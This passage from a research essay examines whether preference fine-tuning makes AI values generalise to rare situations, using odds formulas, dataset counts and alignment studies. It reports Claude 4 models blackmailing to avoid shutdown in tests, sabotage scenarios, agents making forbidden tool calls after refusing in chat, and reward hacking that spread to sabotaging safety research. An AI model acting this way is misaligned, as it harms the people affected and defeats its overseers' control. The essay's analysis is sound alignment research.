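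In an invented example, an agent finds the compromising emails and can only leave them alone or use them as a threat. The reference model leaves them alone 20% of the time, so the odds of good behaviour are 1 to 4. Fine-tuning multiplies these odds by exp(margin/β), where the *reward margin* is the reward for the good response minus the reward for the bad one. A margin of 4β multiplies the odds by about 55, which raises the chance of good behaviour to about 93%. The table compares this case with a more common situation, where the reference model behaves well 60% of the time, and a much worse one, where it does so only 1% of the time.

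| Reward margin | Reference model good 1% of the time | Good 20% of the time | Good 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 60% |
| 1.39β | 4% | 50% | 86% |
| 4β | 36% | 93% | 99% |

The bottom row supports the case for fine-tuning fairly well. A margin of 4β in both the 20% and 60% situations shrinks the gap between them from 40 percentage points to about 6. Overcoming rarity also takes a fairly small increase in margin. If the starting odds are ten times worse, the margin has to grow by about 2.3β to reach the same result.

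Pretraining still matters, though. The odds of good behaviour are six times as high in the common situation as in the rare one, exactly as before. The model now misbehaves about 7% of the time in the rare situation and 1% in the common one, which could be a serious difference for an agent that acts thousands of times a day.

The top row shows that if the reward doesn't distinguish the two responses, the model keeps behaving like the reference model. This may be common for values, since Bhatia and colleagues found that the two responses in standard preference pairs often express nearly the same values.

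Real training only approximates the formula. Korbak and colleagues note that a language model may be unable to represent the ideal probabilities exactly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that in practice, using an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. The table shows which quantities matter, but it is not suitable for predicting a particular model's failure rate.

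Developers seem able to produce large shifts when they know about a problem. *Alignment is not solved* describes a mixture of supervised examples, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model, all aimed at the kind of misbehaviour in the blackmail case. The rate of this misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. This shows that post-training can overcome a bad starting point in a situation that is rare in pretraining text, at least once someone has noticed the situation. Because the mixture included several kinds of training, the result doesn't show what preference comparisons would have achieved alone.

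### Situations that fine-tuning didn't sample

The objective averages only over training prompts. A prompt that isn't in the training set contributes nothing to that average, so the objective doesn't favour good behaviour there over bad. The same is true of direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The formula doesn't fill this gap, because it treats each prompt separately. If a model were a table in which every prompt had its own row of probabilities, fine-tuning on chat requests about blackmail would change the rows for those requests but not the row for the inbox case. Good behaviour in the inbox case would stay at 20% however many other examples of decency the developer added.

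In a language model, the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so changing them to discourage threats in chat will usually change other answers as well. The argument for fine-tuning depends on whether those other changes go in the right direction and are large enough. If the model learns a general disposition against coercion, much of the 4β margin should reappear when the agent opens the inbox, but if it learns a response only for chat requests, the margin there could be close to zero.

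In RLHF, a reward model affects the language model only through the prompts that the developer includes in reinforcement learning. If none of them resembles the inbox case, the language model still has to generalise to it, even if the reward model would correctly give the threat a low score. This limits the argument about judging and achieving, because the reward model judges during training and the language model has to act afterwards.

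### Measuring how much carries over

Rearranging the same formula gives a way to check. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward a model has in effect been trained to maximise equals

β × log(fine-tuned probability ÷ reference probability)

plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. This is the *implicit reward*. The extra term disappears when comparing two responses, so a researcher can work out the margin between a good response and a bad one just from the probabilities before and after fine-tuning. They can do this for any prompt, including prompts that the training left out.

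Suppose fine-tuning raises good behaviour from 60% to 99% in common situations that it sampled, and from 20% to 60% in a rare situation that it didn't. Both improvements are about 40 percentage points, but the odds of good behaviour in the rare situation rose only sixfold, which takes a margin of about 1.8β, compared with at least 4β in the common ones. So less than half of the margin carried over to the rare situation. If all of it had, the model would behave well there about 93% of the time.

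This measure requires the model's probabilities before and after training, or enough sampled answers to estimate them. Long answers differ in style and length as well as values, so the researcher has to compare answers that differ mainly in values. The calculation also works after SFT or document training, but there it only describes how the model changed, because that training didn't maximise a reward.

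Researchers have used implicit rewards to study generalisation, though apparently not to rare moral situations. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the implicit reward from DPO with a separately trained reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Both fitted the training comparisons about equally well. On five sets of comparisons that differed from the training data, the implicit reward was less accurate than the separate model by 3% on average and 7% at worst. This small loss gives some reason to think that what a model learns from comparisons extends beyond its training prompts.

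*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) discusses a theoretical result by Im and Li. They proved that under certain conditions an implicit reward generalises well to new prompts if the possible responses are the same as in training. This fits a choice between two stock answers, such as agreeing and refusing, better than moral advice, which has to change with the situation.

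This kind of accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the margin, because a reward is accurate on a comparison if it ranks the better response higher by any amount. In the inbox example, a margin of 0.1β in favour of leaving the emails alone would count as correct, but it would raise good behaviour only from 20% to about 22%.

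## The case that fine-tuning covers only what it samples

A third view holds that fine-tuning mainly changes a model's behaviour in situations close to its examples, and that elsewhere the model behaves much as it would have after pretraining alone. People who hold this view can accept that pretrained models know a lot about morality and that fine-tuning can outweigh a bad starting point. But they doubt that training a model on chat about blackmail does much to improve its behaviour as an agent reading email.

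This argument differs from the one based on obscure facts, because rarity in pretraining text isn't harmful in itself. A situation is dangerous if fine-tuning missed it and the pretrained model would handle it badly, perhaps because the pretraining text contains many bad examples.

### Why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's investigation of the Claude 4 models. Its fictional workplace tests gave a model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Kutasov and colleagues. The models could recognise blackmail and still commit it. In one typical case, a model noted that using personal information as leverage "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and went ahead because a shutdown would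 end its work.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations, each of which predicts a different effect from further training. If the safety training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, more safety training should make the model worse. If training for other skills caused it (a model might learn to pursue goals relentlessly in coding tasks and then do the same in an office), more training for those skills should make the model worse. If the safety training had a gap, more of the same safety training should make little difference.

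When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, concentrating on alignment data, the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off early. This is roughly what would happen if the training data missed some kinds of situation, and the safety data did contain too little tool use. Most of that data was for RLHF, so this explanation concerns preference fine-tuning. The same kind of data had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat.

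Two other findings suggested that the rewards were not teaching blackmail. Misbehaviour fell when the researchers improved the examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or trained the model on documents meant to change its predictions about how AIs behave. And models that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning kept their lead throughout.

The evidence against accidental rewards seems fairly good, but the evidence against bad generalisation from other skills is weaker. The reinforcement learning in these experiments used environments aimed at harmlessness rather than the mathematics and coding environments that might have caused the problem. Better examples could also reduce misbehaviour whatever its cause. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the gap was "largely responsible", which seems about right.

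Training for other skills can do this kind of damage. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes tasks that a model could complete within its set limits but that earned more reward if it broke them. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the finished work, violations could become frequent even if such tasks were a minority of the training data, and they spread to new tasks. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help such a model, because the reward itself reinforces the violations.

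### Changing the AI's name

If the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AIs, it should behave worse when the scenario seems to be about another AI. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 a sabotage scenario set in cancer research and replacing the AI's name with randomly chosen ones. The model misbehaved significantly more often under other names than as Claude, although the rate was still quite high for Claude.

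A model with a disposition against sabotage would respond to sabotage whatever the AI is called. So part of what fine-tuning taught the model seems to have been tied to the character of Claude. The name can't be the whole explanation, since the model also misbehaved under its own name.

The test doesn't quite isolate fine-tuning, though. Claude Sonnet 4's pretraining text probably included descriptions of Claude as a cautious assistant, so some of the difference could come from pretraining. A model acting under another name may also be more likely to respond as though the exercise were fiction.

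### What falling back might involve

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this could work. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires predicting what the people in it will do. Post-training then refines one character, the assistant, but the model still draws on other characters from its pretraining text, including fictional AIs.

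In one demonstration, the researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". This is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it. But the opening had already said that the model had a secret goal, so the model only had to choose what the goal was.

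On this account, pretraining and fine-tuning both affect every response, so a model doesn't switch between a fine-tuned mode and a pretrained one. Pretraining matters more where fine-tuning provided less guidance, as in the formula for RLHF. Researchers could test this directly by measuring how often the same model misbehaves before and after post-training, in situations further and further from its fine-tuning data, and checking whether the two rates converge.

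*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models given further training tend to drift back towards their pretraining distribution, and that this "elasticity" is stronger in larger models and models with more pretraining data. This sounds similar to the blackmail case, but elasticity comes from changing the model's parameters again, whereas in the blackmail case the same model was given an unfamiliar prompt.

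Further training that reverses fine-tuning may not fully return a model to its pretrained state, even when a test of behaviour shows no difference. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned from positive film reviews and then received opposing training until their behaviour scored the same as at the start. In one set of runs, the model with the most initial training still gave each token of those reviews about 13% more probability, on average, than the untouched model did.

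### Refusing in chat but acting with tools

Other researchers have found that models Anthropic didn't train behave differently in chat and with tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave each harmful request to five open models, once in plain chat and once with tools available, such as one for wiring money and one for changing a student's grade. Overall, when given tools, the models made a forbidden tool call, such as one that skipped a required authorisation, for between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model.

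| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusal, neutral instructions | Unsafe call after refusal, with safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 37% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% |

Model size didn't predict the gap. Command R's low figures are less impressive than they look, because it rarely used tools, and when it did so for a harmful request, the call was always unsafe. The last column shows that safety reminders helped Gemma and Llama a great deal, so they could often behave more safely but didn't by default once they had tools.

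The versions with tools also mentioned the tools by name, so the wording changed along with the setting. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by using identical prompts with and without tools. Again, models that followed the rules in text broke them when they had tools.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a *refusal direction*, a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In four of the five models, it was weaker with tools than in chat. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then made no call. The weaker refusal direction therefore explains only part of the gap.

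These studies support the claim that good behaviour learned in one setting can fail to appear in another, but they don't show that the pretraining prior determines what models do there. Training in tool use may have taught models to make whatever call they are prompted to make. Refusing a user's harmful request is also different from declining to blackmail someone when no user has suggested it.

### Why skills might carry over better than values

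A separate argument, which doesn't depend on gaps in the data, is that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made this argument in 2022. He expects that an AI will at some point become good enough at subjects like physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the world, and that the good behaviour it learned in training will break down.

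The central analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced a taste for food and sex, not a desire to have as many descendants as possible. When humans became clever enough to understand this, they didn't adopt that desire, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

Soares explains the difference by comparing capabilities to a well that learning systems slide into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking and planning because the same simple logic underlies them. But an agent can think well in pursuit of almost any goal, and there's no comparable pull towards the goals its developers want. Increasing skill may even undermine some of its training, since a capable planner can see that surviving helps with most goals, including ones that conflict with accepting shutdown.

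Soares could still accept the optimists' point that judging is easier than achieving, since people who use contraception can understand what natural selection favours without pursuing it.

Soares also said in advance that good answers to moral dilemmas would be little evidence either way. This is reasonable if the answers only show what a model knows, but it makes the theory difficult to test. Soares might reconsider if models passed certain capability thresholds without a collapse in alignment, but those thresholds aren't specified in the argument.

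By 2026, other researchers had developed a more detailed version of this argument. They accept that neural networks favour simple solutions and that this helps skills generalise. The world is fairly regular, so a simple program that predicts it well has to contain a decent description of it. But the simplest program that scores well in value training may not have the values the trainers intended, because the scoring contains mistakes. For example, if raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, a sincere model will score lower than a flattering one.

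On this view, the main obstacle is that a model could understand a new situation very well and still pursue something slightly different from what its developers meant. This differs from *overfitting*, in which a model learns its examples too closely and does poorly on new ones.

Skills are more robust to such mistakes because almost any training task rewards clear thinking, even a badly designed one. Errors in skills also tend to get noticed. A model with a bad habit in arithmetic will get engineering calculations wrong, and it can trace the problem. But a habit of making people emotionally dependent on it won't cause a failure that the model would recognize as one. The model might notice the habit, but whether it tries to change depends on the values it already has.

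How much this matters depends partly on how strongly training favours the wrong disposition. Suppose the RLHF formula applied to dispositions as it does to responses. If a sincere disposition received 0.1β less reward than a flattering one, its odds relative to the flattering one would fall by only about 10%, so a mostly sincere model would stay mostly sincere. With a larger reward difference or a much weaker penalty on drift, the flattering disposition could become the more likely one.

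### Gaps and wrong dispositions

Both arguments predict that a model could pass its training and then misbehave, but they call for different remedies. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and therefore generalise differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a famous example, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a level learned to run to the right.

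More varied data would help that agent, because always running right would fail whenever the coin was on the left. Likewise, examples of tool use should help a model that has learned to avoid coercion only in chat.

But some wrong dispositions also fit the varied data. Suppose a model has learned to do whatever its evaluators will approve of. If its developer adds the inbox scenario to the training, the model will leave the emails alone, just as it will act correctly in every other scenario where evaluators approve of the right action. It might behave differently only when it expects nobody to check, or when evaluators would approve of something bad. Developers can't correct this by adding more situations. They need better judgments or a way to detect what the model is pursuing.

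More variety could make this problem worse. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. That is plausible, because every environment reinforces reward-seeking, but only some reinforce a more specific habit. The claim is still a hypothesis, and it concerns reinforcement learning, not training on demonstrations or documents.

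A coverage gap should cause trouble mainly in unfamiliar situations, but a wrong disposition can also cause trouble in very common ones, as when a model flatters someone about a bad novel. So even if Soares is right, his claim gives little reason to think a model's moral failures will be more common in situations that are rare in pretraining text. The diagnosis of Claude 4 is much more relevant to that question.

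### Can developers fill the gaps?

Defenders of fine-tuning answer the coverage argument by saying that a developer who can diagnose a gap can fill it. Claude 4's failure with tools shows that one fine-tuning mixture was narrow, not that fine-tuning has to be. The blackmail disappeared from Anthropic's tests after the company changed its training.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) also supports this reply. The researchers trained models to act safely in settings where the models could take real actions, including when a legitimate request carried risks. They then trained the models to be more helpful and expected much of the safety to disappear, but 84% of the gains survived. Models can therefore learn to use tools safely and mostly keep that behaviour through further training, although this doesn't show that it extends to unfamiliar situations.

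*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training models on new kinds of decisions as well as new contexts. These decisions could include whether to evade human control, or how to run the world if the model had the chance. Such training could backfire if it amounted to lying to a model intelligent enough to reason about it.

This reply works only if someone notices the gap first. Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. Blackmail is hard to overlook, but careless advice about shipping horseshoe crabs might never attract attention. Developers can also fix the behavior they found and leave the rest of the gap open. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations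 unlike its training.

Still, Claude 4's training data lacked a whole kind of setting, not a single scenario, and developers could see that people were starting to use models as agents. If most gaps are this broad, developers might be able to anticipate them by varying a few things, such as the available tools, the length of the task and whether a person is present. But they could never cover every gap if they had to teach concern for each neglected animal and the right response to each unfamiliar conflict separately.

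## How densely values are trained in practice

Defenders of fine-tuning say that developers train a model's values repeatedly but rarely return to an obscure fact. Researchers can check the part of this claim that concerns data wherever the data is public, but "dense" training could mean several things. A million comparisons between polite and rude replies to insults would train values heavily, but only for one kind of situation. Comparisons that covered many situations would still teach few values if both responses to each question were equally decent.

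The number of examples that bear on values matters, and so do the number of different situations they contain and the size of the *value gap*, which is how clearly the preferred and rejected responses in a comparison differ in the values they express. Public data seems to do best on the number of examples and worst on the value gap.

### Counting examples

*Alignment Pretraining* lists in its main text about 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or 7%, and 26,000 among 270,000 pairs for preference fine-tuning, or just under 10%. Safety is a small part of this post-training mixture, but 176,000 examples is still far more training than a model gets on an obscure fact.

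The safety examples, though, come from three public collections that deal mainly with toxic language and with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. They offer much less guidance on what an AI should do when it could itself deceive people or gain power over them.

Counting only safety examples may be too strict, since other comparisons can also train values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a much broader standard in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They had a language model judge 334,610 preference pairs from six public datasets against 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. For each value, the model estimated the probability that each response followed the value better than the other. A pair counted as relevant to a value if the two probabilities differed by at least 0.5. By this standard, 82% were relevant to at least one value.

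That seems to support the premise that values bear on a large share of fine-tuning examples. But a pair counted if it involved any of 66 values, which include avoiding filler, fixing only the bug the user asked about, and not asking needless questions. A comparison that favours a short answer over a padded one trains a value in this sense, but it probably won't help an agent decide what to do with compromising emails.

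The share of examples that touch any of the 66 values may be lower in SFT data. Liu and colleagues also searched about 50,000 examples from Tulu 3, an open SFT mixture, and found at least 19,748 that touched none of them, even though their sample had a higher proportion of safety data than the full mixture.

### Examples that favour a value and examples that don't

A comparison that involves honesty can also teach a model to be less honest. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used a model to label the values in four of the same six datasets, then counted the pairs in which only one response expressed a given value. The table shows six of their 15 values.

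| Value | Pairs where only one response expresses it | Share where that response was preferred | Answers expressing it after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 47% | 71% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 45% | 25% |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 46% | 14% |
| Privacy | 6,425 | 49% | 15% |
| Justice | 3,590 | 52% | 50% |
| Discretion | 2,628 | 45% | 5% |

Raters rejected the response that expressed honesty more often than they chose it. The other response may have been just as honest without making a point of it, or better in some other way, so this doesn't mean that the raters liked dishonesty. The labels are also imperfect. People who checked samples agreed with the honesty label 84% of the time but with the empathy label only 38% of the time, perhaps because they expect every chatbot to sound empathetic.

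Still, the argument for fine-tuning relies on examples that favour honesty, and 31,483 comparisons may have little overall effect if about half of them point the other way. Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) found in *Where do LLM values come from?* that opposing examples can partly cancel out. A model they trained on a helpfulness dataset came to give less weight to safety, and the effect was stronger when they kept only the half of the data that pushed in that direction.

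The last column of the table comes from an experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Arora and colleagues reversed pairs where necessary so that the preferred response always expressed the value, trained a separate model on each value, and instructed it to express that value. The number of pairs did not predict the result well. Justice appeared in half of the answers after training on 3,590 pairs, while honesty appeared in only a quarter after training on nearly nine times as many. But the test prompts asked for essays, poems and similar writing about political issues, where justice comes up naturally and curiosity may not. Prompts asking for personal advice would probably have given a different comparison.

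### The range of situations

Liu and colleagues wanted to train a separate model on each of their 66 values, so they needed a separate set of preference pairs for each. They could get 4,000 pairs for only 49 of the values. This is probably the best published evidence that public preference data covers some values much more thinly than others.

Falling below the threshold of 4,000 pairs doesn't mean the other 17 values are absent from the data. Many pairs were relevant to several values, but Liu and colleagues could assign each pair to only one. They also chose 4,000 as a compromise, since a lower threshold would have included more values with less data for each. A value could have a few thousand relevant pairs and still be excluded.

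In another way, 49 out of 66 makes the coverage look better than it is. The constitution yielded 211 principles, but Liu and colleagues dropped those they couldn't test in a single exchange with a user, such as principles that apply only when a model has tools, has special instructions from the business deploying it, or comes under pressure over a long conversation. They also dropped principles whose violation a model would refuse to write, such as never helping to build biological weapons. These choices were sensible for their experiment, but they left the 66 values best suited to chat data. Public preference data may well cover the others worse.

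The count also covers only the values on the list. None of the 66 descriptions mentions animals, so a dataset could contain plenty of pairs for every listed value and still include nothing relevant to horseshoe crabs.

In a parallel SFT experiment, Liu and colleagues had a model write 5,000 examples for each of the 66 values, including the 17 that lacked preference pairs. The model first listed 100 kinds of conversation in which the value might matter, then wrote varied requests for each kind. Researchers using this method can choose the number of examples almost freely, but the range of situations still depends on what the model generates.

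Nobody seems to have counted the distinct moral situations in a preference dataset. Counting prompts would overstate the number, because different prompts can describe much the same situation. Sun and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They tried to predict how a dataset would change a model's values by averaging the direction in which each example seemed to push the model, and using 1% of the examples gave similar predictions to using the whole dataset. The values that a dataset teaches on average therefore seem to be spread throughout it. But a situation that appears in only a few dozen examples would barely affect an average, so this result is only weak evidence about whether the dataset covers rare situations.

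### When models acquire their stances

Bhatia and colleagues traced models' values through training to see which stage changed them. They started with four pretrained models, two sizes of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two of Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). At regular intervals during post-training, they asked each model 550 value-laden questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They adapted the questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these estimates to measure the model's stance on each topic at that point in training. Two of them checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

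They used two measures of change. *Drift magnitude* is how much the probability of a stance changes between the start and end of a training stage. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, made the smaller Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to stay neutral on immigration. The drift time was 0.09, so the model had made nearly all of this change after 9% of training.

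By contrast, SFT on Alpaca, a dataset of machine-generated instructions and answers, left the same model's neutrality almost unchanged but raised its support for immigration by 15 points. The datasets differ in the same way. Of the examples related to the 11 topics, 72% were neutral in WildChat, while 67% were supportive in Alpaca. Most of the neutral WildChat answers that the researchers examined more closely were refusals to take a side, which were typical of GPT-3.5, the model that wrote them. The models picked up political views from examples of how to answer questions, although neither dataset was meant to teach such views.

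Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 pairs from each. They tried PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm used in RLHF), DPO, and SimPO, which is similar to DPO but doesn't compare the model with a fixed copy of itself. They conclude that preference fine-tuning changed the models' stances little or not at all.

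"Little" is fair for most of the results, but on climate action, training on UltraFeedback raised support by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO. Both changes are larger than Alpaca's effect on the immigration results.

### Widening the value gap

The preference data might have had little effect because the paired responses expressed similar values. Bhatia and colleagues compared the stances of the two responses in each relevant pair and found little difference between them in most pairs. The responses differed mainly in length, tone and writing style.

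To test this explanation, they built a dataset with a wide gap. A model wrote two responses to each of 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some copies of the models to prefer the supporting responses and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows results for the smaller Llama model when it started from SFT on WildChat. Each figure is the increase, in percentage points, in how likely the model was to take the preferred stance.

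| Algorithm | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +53 | +46 | +84 | +90 |
| SimPO | +15 | +2 | +43 | 0 |
| PPO | 0 | +8 | −1 | +1 |

The DPO results show that preference comparisons can overturn what a model learned in SFT. A model that had almost always stayed neutral on abortion could come to support or oppose it, depending only on which response was preferred. So when preference fine-tuning barely changes a model's values, it may be because the data contained nothing for the model to learn.

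It's less clear why PPO and SimPO changed so little. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the PPO result to the penalty for drifting from the SFT model, and they found larger changes with a weaker penalty. They think SimPO stops adjusting a model once the preferred response is ahead by a set margin. But they also used a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, that was 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two. They took these settings from earlier work on each algorithm, so the comparison is reasonable for a developer choosing between standard recipes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

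PPO also had much larger effects on models that had started from Alpaca. When the training favored opposition to progressive economic policies, opposition rose by 54 points with PPO, compared with 31 with DPO. The paper gives identical figures for a Llama and a Qwen model, probably because of a copying mistake, so it's safer to count this as one result. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that RLHF generally can't change a model's values.

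### Stances and other values

A model's stance on a public issue is a narrow proxy for its moral competence. Decent people disagree about immigration, and a model could move from neutrality to support without getting better or worse at advising someone who is grieving. Two answers being compared can also take the same stance but differ greatly in the values they express. If one answer about immigration admits that the evidence for its position is weak and the other exaggerates, preferring the first rewards honesty.

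Bhatia and colleagues found hardly any value gap in most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs, while Liu and colleagues found a clear difference on at least one value in 93% and 86% of the pairs they judged from the same datasets. The counts probably differ because Bhatia and colleagues looked only for political and social stances, whereas the 66 values Liu and colleagues used include many aspects of being a good assistant. The data seems to provide a lot of training in how to answer helpfully and very little in which side to take on political and social issues.

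Ordinary preference pairs can also be quite effective once someone sorts them by value. Liu and colleagues trained models on sets of 4,000 pairs, choosing pairs for each set whose two responses differed clearly on the same value. Averaged over the values, this training and their supervised fine-tuning each closed 26% to 42% of the distance between a model's starting behaviour and perfect adherence to the value it was trained on, depending on the model. In the original datasets, the same pairs are mixed with others that reward different values or none.

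Even when two responses differ in values, a model may not learn the value if they also differ in style. *Deep Value Benchmark* gives models examples of choices in which a value and a style always go together. For instance, someone might always choose formal answers that avoid harm over informal answers that promote justice. The models then predict whether that person would choose a formal answer that promotes justice or an informal one that avoids harm. Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the models tended to follow the style instead.

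That test is deliberately difficult because its examples fit either explanation equally well. Real datasets aren't so completely confounded, but if most of their pairs differ more in style than in values, a model trained on them could easily learn the style.

### Preference training that makes a model less safe

Olmo 3, the open model whose recipe *Alignment Pretraining* borrows, is a partial exception to the finding that SFT settles a model's values. Sun and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version after each stage of training, using 43,960 questions that each involved an implicit choice between two of 265 values. The ranking of values they derived from the answers changed most in DPO and in the SFT stage that taught the model to follow instructions. It changed least in the final reinforcement learning stage, probably because the rewards came only from tasks with checkable answers.

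SFT made the model safer, and it gave more weight to values such as responding carefully to trauma. DPO partly undid this, as the model then gave less weight to those values and complied more with harmful requests. In one case, it learned to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The borrowed recipe includes 26,000 safety pairs, so if Olmo's own DPO data was similar, the safety examples were evidently not enough to outweigh the rest.

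These results don't directly contradict those of Bhatia and colleagues, because the studies used different DPO data and a ranking of 265 values can detect changes that a test of political stances would miss. Sun and colleagues also found that many values in their test rise or fall together depending on how readily a model refuses requests. Much of the change may therefore reflect a single tendency to comply rather than changes in hundreds of separate values.

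Arora and colleagues found a pattern closer to the one in *Value Drifts*. They trained models by DPO on pairs in which only the preferred response expressed a certain value, this time without instructing the models to express it. The share of answers expressing the value rose from less than 2% to between 5% and 11% in pretrained models, but only from about 3% to a little over 4% in models that had already been through SFT. The value gap in these pairs was smaller than in the dataset Bhatia and colleagues wrote, where the two responses took opposite sides. Arora and colleagues also adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited the effect.

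### Private data

The leading laboratories' data may be very different. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and the controlled experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Laboratories can also pay for unpublished comparisons or have a model write them. Anthropic's method of ranking responses against its constitution could produce many pairs of responses that differ widely on the values the constitution discusses.

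Limited evidence suggests that SFT also matters most in at least one private pipeline. Bhatia and colleagues cite a later analysis of Google's Gemini, which found that SFT was mainly responsible for the model's safety properties. If that is common, a model's conduct may depend more on the example answers it imitates than on the comparisons that follow, and a count of preference pairs would leave out much of its value training.

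A laboratory that writes its own data can fairly easily fill a small gap in the values it covers by having a model write one response that honours a value and one that violates it. Private data therefore probably covers the values a developer has listed much more densely than public data does, but it could have many of the same gaps.

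## Whether training in some situations carries over to others

No amount of training on values can cover every situation. Researchers can test whether the training carries over to situations it missed by leaving some out on purpose and testing the model on them. Some experiments leave out only particular scenarios and train the model on others of the same kind. Others leave out a whole subject, a kind of task or a value. The more the test differs from the training, the more strongly an improvement suggests that the model has acquired a disposition.

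### How bad behaviour spreads

Some of the clearest evidence that narrow training can have broad effects comes from experiments that made models worse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models became badly misaligned in ways unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, describe a similar experiment at OpenAI. They trained a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Its scores on two health tests fell by 0.35 and 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores on three general tests of alignment fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27, so the damage was about as large outside medicine as within it. (A model that had first been through reinforcement learning lost much less outside medicine.)

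Reinforcement learning can also spread bad behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to *reward hack*, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. At about the same point in training, the models started trying to sabotage safety research.

One explanation is that narrow training changes which characters from its pretraining text a model resembles. A person who gives dangerous medical advice is probably careless or malicious in other ways too, so a model that learns to give such advice may become more like that sort of person in general. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that correspond to toxic characters. Strengthening these patterns made a model misbehave on a wide range of tasks.

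These results are hard to reconcile with the strict view that fine-tuning changes behaviour only in the kinds of situations it samples. But they don't show that good behaviour carries over as easily as bad behaviour. Most assistants already behave well in most conversations, so there is more room to make them worse than to make them better.

### Training on health conversations

Jagadeesh and colleagues wanted to know whether good behaviour would carry over too. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown), and of 12 domains, such as medicine, law and creative writing. A model combined these into realistic conversations, each with its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a user has 50 minutes to make the status lights on warehouse robots look brighter for a VIP visit. This would mean changing the firmware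 of 620 robots, most of which are in the middle of a job. A good answer does not risk updating the whole fleet just to make it look better.

The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and rewarded answers that met the criteria. This is closer to constitution-based training than to RLHF, because the reward came from written criteria rather than people's comparisons of answers. They trained a second model from the same starting point, with the same compute, on the standard mixture alone.

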